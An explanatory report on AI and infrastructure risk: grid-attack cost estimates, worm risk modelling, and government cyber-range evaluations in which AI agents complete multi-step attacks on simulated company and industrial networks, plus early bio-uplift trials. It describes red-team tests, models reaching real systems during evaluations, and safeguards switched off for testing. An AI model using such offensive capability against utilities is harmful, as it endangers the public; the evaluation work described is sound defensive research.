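The Polish attack of 29 December 2025 was much more ambitious than its result suggests. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national team that handles such incidents, says attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers, in freezing weather. The attackers wanted only to destroy. They cut the link between the wind and solar farms and the grid operators, but the farms kept producing electricity. Security software blocked the attack on the large plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, disclosed that attackers had also shut down a steam turbine at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Staff responded fast enough that nobody lost heating.

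CERT Polska found that the traces overlap heavily with those of a known hacking group that the US government has tied to Russia's security service. So a capable attacker, probably a state, hit dozens of energy sites on the same day but caused no blackout. One reason is that the sites were small. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped producing.

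Experts disagree about whether modern grids are more vulnerable to attack. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory that works for the US government, argues that solar panels and batteries make a grid more resilient, because an attacker has to disrupt many more devices to cause a blackout. But *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a senior energy official, Alexander Fitzsimmons, who fears that a growing grid gives adversaries more places to attack. The attack in Poland gives some support to both views. The new sites there were easy to attack in bulk, partly by automated means, but losing them had little effect.

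### The $100 billion blackout

In a July 2026 study of the US grid for GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe starts from the $100 billion attack and asks what it would involve. That attack leaves around 100 million people, nearly a third of the US population, without power for a week.

100 million people × 7 days × 24 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

$100 billion ÷ 700 million person-days ≈ $143 per person per day

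The cost per person is plausible. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so a loss of $143 a day is a little over half of normal output. The blackout of August 2003, the largest in North American history, provides a rough check. It hit about 50 million people, and the official US-Canadian investigation put the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. If people were without power for a day on average, that was 1.2 billion person-hours, which comes to about $7 billion at van der Merwe's rate of about $6 an hour. If businesses made up half of their lost output afterwards, the blackout would have to last two weeks rather than one to cause the same loss.

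If all 225,000 customers lost power for six hours, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid caused 1.35 million customer-hours of outage, about 12,000 times less than 16.8 billion person-hours. A customer is a household or business rather than a person, so the true gap may be nearer 5,000 times. If the outage lasted three hours and each customer is counted as one person, the gap is about 25,000 times. All three figures roughly fit van der Merwe's description of the gap as "four orders of magnitude".

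A similar attack on a richer place would still do far less than $100 billion in damage. UK Construction Media reports on research that modelled attacks on London's electricity networks, based partly on the Ukrainian case, and put the lost output at between £20.6 million and £111.4 million. The higher estimate would have to be several hundred times larger to reach $100 billion. The collapse of the entire Spanish and Portuguese grids caused at most 800 million person-hours of blackout, about a twentieth of the total in van der Merwe's scenario.

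GovAI's study covers two ways an attack could cause a catastrophic blackout. In one, attackers physically damage critical equipment, and the blackout lasts because replacements are slow to arrive. In the other, they trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

The first is hard because it requires breaking machines with software. The best-known success is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Halstead and Righetti cite a former CIA director's estimate that the operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including the spying and the mock centrifuges used for testing. It may have delayed Iran's nuclear program by several months. The attackers in van der Merwe's scenario would have to do something similar to many machines belonging to different companies.

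In the second, causing the blackout might be easier than sustaining it. Operators would start to restore power at once, as they did in Spain within hours, so the attackers would have to keep cutting it off again for a week while engineers hunted for them and switched to manual control.

Van der Merwe concludes that the limiting factor on both routes seems to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A Council on Foreign Relations paper reached a similar conclusion about the US grid, which has roughly 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. It says that disrupting the grid would be "extremely difficult but not impossible", and would take months of planning and a team with broad expertise. The paper also considers security measures unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary, so the difficulty lies more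 in the scale of the attack than in breaking into any one company.

The number of targets matters so much because each one adds a risk of discovery. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers must hide inside each utility's network until the chosen day, that they have a 2 percent chance of being discovered in each network, and that one discovery alerts everyone.

| Targets | Chance that nobody finds the attackers, at 2 percent risk each | At 1 percent risk each |
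|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 percent | 99 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent | 90 percent |
| 100 | 13 percent | 37 percent |

An AI tool that halved the risk of discovery at each utility would barely change an attacker's chance of staying hidden at one utility, but it would nearly triple the chance of staying hidden across 100. The example understates attackers' chances in one respect, because a discovery does not always lead to a general alarm. At the large Polish plant, there were signs of an intruder months before the attack.

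The attack in Poland also shows that the number of targets alone can mislead. The attackers reached more than 30 farms in one morning, but the farms were similar, so the attackers could repeat much the same actions at each. Large power stations and control centres differ far more from one another. Van der Merwe's constraint is therefore best read as a limit on attacking many different targets at once, where each needs its own preparation.

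### Whether AI could supply the coordination

*Superintelligence Strategy* takes a more alarming view, arguing that AI could enable "rogue actors" to attack infrastructure with programs that search continuously for weaknesses, adapt to defences and coordinate assaults on several targets at once. If so, AI would ease the constraint that van der Merwe identifies, because a group that cannot hire 100 specialists might run 100 copies of an agent instead.

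Both claims could be true, because they concern AI systems of different ability. A system that helps write attack code or read an industrial manual removes only a small part of the work, while one that could run an entire campaign against different kinds of targets would remove most of it. Van der Merwe replies that such a system would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. A small gang with a model that could do the work of a state's cyber command would have many other uses for it, some of which would be ruinous without causing anything close to a week-long blackout.

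This is a good reason not to use the $100 billion blackout as a warning sign. AI companies promise to add stricter safeguards when models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and models would reach a threshold tied to this scenario late. The same argument is a weaker reason to be calm about the grid, because a model that poses worse dangers elsewhere can still cause a blackout.

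The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. GovAI's study finds it unclear how making attacks easier would affect these states' behavior, since they seem to hold back mostly for fear of retaliation or escalation. AI that made an attack easier would not reduce the damage from a war that might follow.

The argument depends on the leading states already being able to carry out such an attack, which is uncertain. If they cannot, AI could give them that ability. The argument also applies only outside active conflict, as van der Merwe says. Once a war has begun, the fear of starting one no longer deters an attack. Georgia Tech says a cyber operation caused the blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the US raid that seized Venezuela's president. Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI will make this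 harder. That problem seems more serious for small attacks than for large ones. Few governments could mount a campaign against hundreds of American targets, so there would be few suspects.

Terrorists have less to fear from retaliation than states do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives this as a reason why small groups might be more willing to attack infrastructure if AI made them able to. At present, the groups that are hardest to deter are also the least capable of a catastrophic attack. The danger would come from a technology that made them capable without making them easier to deter.

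A state might also want to limit a blackout's damage to avoid retaliation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes two imagined attacks on power systems by capable states. In the smaller one, tens of thousands of customers in several counties lose power for hours or days, which also disrupts hospitals, telephone networks and factories. In the larger one, the state prepares to knock out a large part of the US grid during a future crisis. It wants to cause billions of dollars in losses and weaken public confidence, but without doing so much damage that the United States would be certain to strike back. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, also expects a large attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because using the best weapons on everything at once would waste them.

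Both of these point to losses well below $100 billion, and so does van der Merwe, who thinks that the easier $10 billion attacks may be a more useful basis for thresholds. At his rate, $10 billion corresponds to 1.68 billion person-hours, which could be 10 million people without power for a week or 70 million for a day. The one-day outage would take only a cascade somewhat larger than the one in 2003, though no attacker has caused one on anything like that scale. The attacker would not have to wreck transformers or keep repair crews from restoring power for a week, which is the hardest part of the $100 billion scenario.

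Van der Merwe thinks the larger scenario is still of some use for understanding attacks on infrastructure in general. He rejects it only as a reason for costly measures aimed at that one scenario.

### Why Lloyd's arrived at a larger sum

The most widely quoted figures for the cost of a grid attack are much higher. *Business Blackout* (2015), which the insurance market Lloyd's of London produced with the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack in which hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. The attack costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. These costs are between two and a half and ten times as high as van der Merwe's, although the number of people who lose power is similar.

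In the Lloyd's scenario, some areas have power again within a day, while others wait for weeks because the attack physically damages generators. Power Magazine's *Cyber Attack on U.S. Grid Could Destroy Dozens of Plants, Cost Billions* reports that the attack destroys dozens of generators. In the extreme version, it disables 100.

The Lloyd's total also depends on what the researchers counted. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact on insurance* (2015), it includes damaged equipment, lost sales at electricity companies and other businesses, indirect losses along supply chains, and long-term effects on the economy. NBC News' *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion* adds that the losses run over five years. A factory that closes for good two years after the blackout would therefore count towards the Lloyd's total,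 but not towards a tally of the national output lost in a single week.

| | GovAI | Lloyd's, main version | Lloyd's, extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without power | About 100 million | 93 million | 93 million or so |
| Duration | Roughly a week | From a day to several weeks | Longer |
| Cost | $100 billion | $243 billion | More than $1 trillion |
| Cost per person affected | $1,000 | About $2,600 | About $11,000 |
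| Days without power that would cost as much at $143 a day | 7 | 18 | 75 |

The bottom row shows that duration alone cannot explain the gap. For the main Lloyd's version to cost $243 billion at van der Merwe's rate, all 93 million people would have to lose power for 18 days, but in the scenario many of them get it back much sooner. The rest of the cost must come from damage and from losses in the years afterwards. Neither total is wrong, but a government planning for recovery needs the five-year cost, while someone comparing blackouts with worms needs to count the costs of both in the same way.

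Insurers would pay only $21.4 billion of the $243 billion loss, and $71.1 billion of the loss in the extreme version, so a headline about insured losses would contain a third set of figures for the same event.

Power Magazine describes the Lloyd's scenario as remote but possible, and Lloyd's does not present it as a prediction. The Lloyd's and van der Merwe estimates of how much an attacker would have to do are closer than their totals suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations paper notes that only 10 percent of the targeted generators have to go down in the Lloyd's scenario. If dozens went down, the attackers must therefore have targeted hundreds, which is the top of van der Merwe's range.

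Measuring damage in money also leaves out deaths. Lloyd's expects mortality to rise as safety systems fail and electric pumps stop supplying water. A winter blackout might well kill more than 50 people, California's threshold for a catastrophe, long before it cost $100 billion. There is less evidence for another common prediction, that public order would break down. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and found no significant civil unrest after them. He adds that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible.

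### Worms, which need no coordination

Most grid attackers fail because they must prepare each target separately. A worm avoids this problem because its author writes one program, and the victims only need to have a piece of widely used software in common.

In the worm study that GovAI published alongside van der Merwe's, Halstead and Righetti found strong evidence in the events of 2017 that making a destructive worm has a single narrow obstacle, which is developing the attack code. In April of that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code that it had obtained from the US National Security Agency, and within two months other people had built it into both WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit" and require, among other things, that it work against more than 10 million systems. The experts they surveyed agreed that developing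 one is much harder than anything else in making a destructive worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

Both worms also did less harm than they could have. Someone was able to halt WannaCry after seven hours because its code included, by mistake, a mechanism for stopping it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that modest changes to the code could have raised the damage from either worm to $100 billion. The grid has had no comparable near miss, since the largest cyberattack on it would have to be about ten thousand times larger to reach that level.

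For each of the five types of attacker in their scale, their calculation uses the chance that an attacker of that type could release such a worm in a given year, the chance that at least one would want to, and the damage the worm would do.

chance that a type of attacker strikes = capability × willingness

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (chance that no type strikes)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage

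This example uses invented numbers for two types of attacker. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a state attacks and a 5 percent chance that a lone professional does. The chance that neither attacks is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855, so the chance of an attack is 14.5 percent. If an attack causes $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1.45 billion a year. If AI gives many more lone professionals the skill they lack, and the chance that one attacks rises to 30 percent, the chance of an attack becomes 1 − (0.90 × 0.70), or 37 percent, and the expected damage rises to $3.7 billion a year. The marginal risk is the difference, $2.25 billion a year.

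The study's own estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year covers only the first major worm, because nobody knows whether a first attack would lead to imitators or better defences. Halstead and Righetti also asked their respondents directly about all such worms in 2026. The median respondent thought a worm costing $10 billion or more would be about three times as likely if the skill were widely available. The median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

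These estimates assumed that, with AI, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work. By default, the survey also assumed that anyone could download the model, with no safeguards. When Halstead and Righetti published in July 2026, they judged that the world had not reached that point, because nobody had released a version of Anthropic's Mythos without strong protections against cyber misuse. But they found it difficult to rule out that an open-weight model of the same quality would bring it to that point.

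Such models may now exist. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in September that companies were using two Chinese open-weight models with "Mythos-like capabilities", GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, which run on a user's own computers and are easier to modify. Nobody has published a study with hackers that would confirm whether such models exist, and similar scores on security tests do not guarantee similar skill at this one task. But the condition no longer looks years away, as it did to the survey's respondents.

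The median respondent expected less damage if developers kept a model behind refusals and monitoring, or if they gave trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less. Several doubted that four months was enough, and some pointed out that a later open release would undo much of the benefit.

### How far calculation can go

The conclusions of the two GovAI studies vary in how much they depend on guesses.

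The estimate of how large a blackout would have to be to cost $100 billion is fairly reliable. It is calculated from the population affected, the duration and the cost per day, so readers who doubt one of these figures can substitute their own. Only very unusual figures would reduce the result to the scale of the 2015 Ukraine blackout. The comparison of obstacles is also fairly reliable, at least for worms, because the 2017 leak was close to a natural experiment. For the grid, van der Merwe's constraint is a judgement about how such attacks would work, and no similar event has tested it.

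The probability estimates are much weaker. The first round of the worm survey had 13 skilled forecasters and eight security experts. The second had the same number of forecasters but only four experts, whom the researchers had chosen largely because they were available. Respondents agreed on the rough size of the risk but disagreed about how willing states are to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. One person might think that states are able but unwilling, and another that they are willing but unable. Multiplying these factors could give both people the same small number, but AI would change their estimates by very different amounts.

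Halstead and Righetti deliberately keep their model simple. Their formula for the marginal risk of worms assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, although the tools that find weaknesses for attackers also find them for the companies that can fix them. The study also leaves out worms that rewrite themselves after release, which could make the estimate too low. Adding every such factor would not necessarily improve the estimate, because each extra input requires another guess, and errors in related guesses can compound.

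Past attacks are a poor guide to the most damage a grid attack could do. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a 2019 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, noted that federal assessments expected cyberattacks could cause widespread outages but were uncertain of the scale. No attack has caused a huge blackout since then. This may be because attackers were unable to cause one, or because those who were able preferred to wait. In the second case, the lack of a blackout is better evidence of deterrence than of the grid's strength. Calculations based on past attacks cannot show which explanation is correct.

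Researchers could test van der Merwe's constraint directly on AI by having a model attack a set of simulated utilities, each with different equipment and defenders. If the model wrote better attack code but could not manage an operation against so many different targets, his conclusion would stand. If it could run the operation, the main obstacle to a catastrophic grid attack would be much smaller than he supposed.

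## Tests of AI models' ability to attack industrial systems

Existing tests measure how much of an attack on a single simulated network an AI agent can carry out alone. In February 2026, the best models completed at most three of the seven steps in a simulated attack on an industrial plant. By May, one model had completed all seven. These tests don't show whether AI could coordinate an attack on hundreds of different utilities, which van der Merwe sees as the main obstacle to causing a catastrophic blackout.

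### How the tests work

The simplest tests are puzzles that each require one skill, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has 96 of these. The easiest are suitable for a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest for an expert with more than ten years' experience. But a real attack involves dozens of steps in sequence, and a model that solves every puzzle might still fail to complete them.

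A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out all the steps of an attack in sequence. Engineers build a simulated network, give the model access to it and a goal, and count how many steps the model completes before it reaches a limit, usually on the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

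A model's score depends partly on the token budget the tester chooses. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the person running the model. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

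Testers report either the average number of steps or the share of runs that finish the whole attack, and the two can tell different stories. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that each depends only on the model's skill:

chance of finishing the attack = (chance of passing one step)³²

A model that passes each step 90 percent of the time finishes about 3 percent of its attacks. At 96 percent it finishes 27 percent, and at 98 percent it finishes 52 percent, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but results can leap in the same way when a model gets past a step that used to stop it.

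### What makes a plant different from an office

Attackers who break into office networks usually want to steal data or hold computers for ransom, but those who break into industrial plants want a physical effect, such as stopping a pump, and have to understand the machinery to get it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats the need for this knowledge, more than the need for access, as the main obstacle. The security company Kaspersky expects the obstacle to shrink, because industrial firms ask public AI models about their engineering problems and the knowledge that collects there could later help attackers. That depends on developers training their models on these questions, which many promise business customers they won't do.

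Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that unexpected traffic or commands can also disturb industrial equipment, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. A clumsy AI agent could therefore cause an outage by accident, but its clumsiness would ruin a plan that depends on staying hidden until a chosen day.

Many attackers reach a plant through its operator's office network, which is one reason Cooling Tower includes office systems. A test on an office network therefore also gives some evidence about the danger to plants.

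### From a few steps to a complete attack

Until the spring of 2026, it was fair to say that AI could not carry out a long attack alone. AISI's paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best single run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps, and the paper called performance on the industrial range "limited".

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on Cooling Tower, The Decoder reported. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

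| Model | Company network, 32 steps | Industrial plant, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens | No step completed reliably |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average for the newest models, 3 at best |
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 steps on average; full attack in 3 of 10 runs | No full attack |
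| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Full attack in 3 of 10 runs | No full attack |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | Full attack in 6 of 10 runs | Full attack in 3 of 10 runs |

Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar results, since three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The table does show that a model can complete the whole task. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, provided that the failures had no consequences. They had none on these ranges, because nobody was defending the networks and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. In a working plant, the first failed attempt might alert the staff or trip the equipment.

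AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, could do 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The difference adds up quickly:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

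If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold, which would take a model from 16-minute tasks to tasks of about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so they had become too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

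The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the newest models are in line with long-term progress rather than a break in the trend. It cites an early 2025 forecast of scores on a programming test, which turned out largely right. Programming differs from hacking but requires similar skills, and METR's figures for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, near AISI's February estimate. The two views can be reconciled, because steady improvement at each step of an attack is enough to take a model from never finishing an attack to finishing most of them within a few months.

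### A network without a planted weakness

The Last Ones could be criticised as unrealistic because its builders deliberately left a way through it. AISI addressed this with Zero Energy, a range with no planted route and stronger defences than the earlier ranges. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research, not that of a power company. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

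Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AI models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. A model with a true success rate of about 74 percent could still succeed in 12 of 12 runs, but even that rate would be well above what Mythos Preview achieved on an easier network.

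The five hours in Constantin's title were the fastest run. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the medians:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A hobbyist on Halstead and Righetti's scale of attackers can spend several days and up to $1,000 on an operation, which is enough to run GPT-6.2 Astra five times. For now, though, a hobbyist couldn't get the models as AISI tested them, because AISI had their cyber safeguards off and the public gets them with the safeguards on.

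AISI lists other reasons for caution. The range had automatic protections but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks, with no real users and no cloud services. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to work their way towards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started as an attacker with a foothold inside the network but no login details. The result is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two separately.

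Other limits of the test may make the result understate the model's ability. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget or better supporting software might improve it. A human expert steering the model might do better still, but AISI did not measure this.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means. This is some evidence that the models' skills work outside simulations. It doesn't show that they could beat an alert defender, because nobody had chosen those systems as examples of good security.

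For power and water, the result matters mainly because the first Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had failed at the office systems in Cooling Tower, and models have since become much better at attacking office networks. AISI's industrial results predate both Astra models, and the best models could now probably do much better than three of ten on that range. But Cooling Tower is a small, undefended simulation of a single plant.

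### What the developers report

According to Thesis9, OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tested almost exactly this ability, and AISI regards the results as support for the rating.

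OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on the riskiest kinds of help. It offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals, whom it also monitors. The danger to the public from this model therefore depends largely on how well those controls work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the earlier model, covers the model's behaviour as well as its skill. One test measures whether the model declines to exploit a tempting decoy during difficult hacking problems, which is more relevant to accidents than to misuse.

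Of the evidence from AI developers, Anthropic's comes closest to an industrial attack. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's model Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic says they needed far less time than a human expert would have. The purpose was to help engineers rehearse more attacks and fix more weaknesses, though Anthropic has an interest in presenting the work as defensive. But an attacker with a good enough simulation could save the same time. The researchers were experts who directed the work, so the exercise doesn't show what a novice could do.

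### The Frenos study of attack plans

The largest published study on industrial systems tested only planning. Frenos, which sells security products for such systems, gave ten AI models information about possible targets, including software that monitors water treatment. The models had to work out the steps that would achieve a given objective. Sabin reports that the study, published in October 2026, included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

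| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The best three | About 90 percent |
| Three others that Frenos counted among the most advanced | 17.9 to 31.9 percent |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2 percent |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2 percent |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250. The margin of error on a score of 36.2 percent would then be roughly six percentage points, far too small to explain the gaps in the table. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether a model that scored 20 percent lacked the skill or had it but its safeguards stopped it from using it. If it lacked the skill, the next version will probably catch up, whereas if its safeguards stopped it, the low score shows that they worked.

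Even a score of 90 percent covers only part of an attack. The models already had information that a real attacker would have to gather, and they did not carry out their plans. Nobody found out whether the plans would have worked at an actual plant, where the drawings may be out of date and the operators can intervene. Such a plan adds little for an attacker who could already plan well, but much more for someone who couldn't have produced one at all. There are many such people if understanding the machinery is the main obstacle in industrial attacks.

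Frenos would gain from alarming its customers, so an independent repeat of its study would be useful. Its numbers still deserve some weight, because AISI, which sells nothing, found that a model could carry out a complete but simple attack on an industrial system. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly basic set-up and that better tools might have raised the scores.

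The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can run unmonitored, did better than three models that Frenos ranked among the most advanced.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was about as good on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

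These results count against Small Wars Journal's description of GLM 5.2 as having "Mythos-like capabilities". GLM 5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as a model from November 2025, whereas Mythos Preview finished the range. NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, was also significantly weaker than the leading models on The Last Ones. When NIST tested models' ability to write attack code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tries, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. The large increase in capable worm-writers that Halstead and Righetti worry about may therefore be somewhat further off than the journal's report suggested.

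If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, one as good as GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September 2026, would come out between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate of the delay may not hold for the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Defenders need to prepare before such a model comes out, and some can do so much faster than others.

### Why defenders of plants gain more slowly

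The skills that help a model attack a network also help it find flaws for people to fix. There are signs that this is happening on a large scale. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The British government also tried AI on its own networks in a project meant to last four weeks. The project found hundreds of possible problems, some critical, and officials extended it.

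The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the network and can put sensors in it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, is less hopeful about the near term. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad fix can do as much damage as an intruder, and often nobody can tell whether a fix has prevented anything, so a person has to approve each step. The two positions are compatible, since Chismon is describing what defenders can do today, while the NCSC is referring to what they could do with enough investment.

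Chismon's point applies with special force to a power station or waterworks. Operators often can't test or upgrade equipment without risking an interruption, and many are short of staff and money. Finding a flaw faster is little help if the fix then waits for the next planned shutdown. The time at risk is roughly

days exposed = days until the operator installs the fix − days an attacker needs to exploit the flaw

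with both counted from the day the flaw becomes public. Take an invented case in which attackers need 60 days, an office installs the fix after 30, and a plant installs it after 300. The office is never exposed, and the plant is exposed for 240 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the office is exposed for 25 days and the plant for 295. Now suppose AI also helps the office install fixes within ten days. Its exposure falls to five days, but the plant still has to wait for its shutdown and stays exposed for 295.

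Plants can also protect themselves by, for example, cutting equipment off from the internet or monitoring the network for intruders. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which draws on figures from the industrial security company Dragos, says that under 10 percent of industrial networks have such monitoring. In 30 percent of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began because someone suspected that something was wrong, and in most of those cases the data that could have confirmed an attack did not exist. The lack of monitoring weakens one of the main caveats about the simulated tests, which is that their ranges have no defenders. That is unrealistic for a well-run bank, but it may be realistic for many small utilities.

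Attackers took a while to use their new AI tools. In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, and experts had seen no matching rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, all of which used known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Fixes already exist for many known weaknesses, so defenders can gain most quickly by installing them. Where a plant's equipment can't take a fix, better protection of the office network in front of it may delay attackers.

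## Trials of how much AI helps with biological and chemical work

An AI agent can attack a computer network by itself, but in biology and chemistry a model mostly gives advice, and a person still has to do the laboratory work. A model's own test scores are therefore a poor guide to the danger, and researchers have to measure how much better people do with its help. A few teams have done this since 2024. People with AI have written better plans and answered many more questions correctly than people with only the web, but in the largest laboratory trial they were no more likely to complete the work.

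### How to measure uplift

The best design is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly decide which volunteers may use AI and which have only the web. If volunteers chose for themselves, the AI group might be keener or more skilled, and nobody could tell whether AI had caused the difference in results. The web is the right comparison because an attacker already has it. Judges score the results without knowing which group produced them (blinding), so their expectations can't affect the scores. The participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may try less hard.

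Researchers can express uplift in two ways:

ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the web alone

difference = success rate with AI − success rate with the web alone

Most of the trials report AI's effect as a ratio of success rates, which looks most dramatic when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. A rise from 1 to 3 percent triples the success rate, though the gain is only two percentage points. The ratio is only 1.7 when the rate rises from 30 to 50 percent, but that rise adds ten times as many capable people.

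The results also depend on what the participants have to do. In a planning exercise, they write out how they would obtain or use a weapon, and experts mark the plan. This shows whether AI helps people find and organise information, but nobody carries out the plan, so mistakes that the experts miss go unnoticed. Written tests can be scored more reliably because a grader can check the answers, but each question covers only a small part of the work. In a laboratory trial, participants have to do the practical work themselves and get results. This comes closest to what an attacker would face, but it takes months, and the materials are harmless for safety reasons.

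### The planning exercises of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early planning exercise by the American research institute RAND, in which teams played attackers preparing a biological attack. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says there were 15 teams of three. According to AI CERTs, which offers AI certifications, the teams had up to 80 hours, and some had only the internet while others also had one of two AI models. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and the average scores with and without AI differed by about a fifth of a point. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

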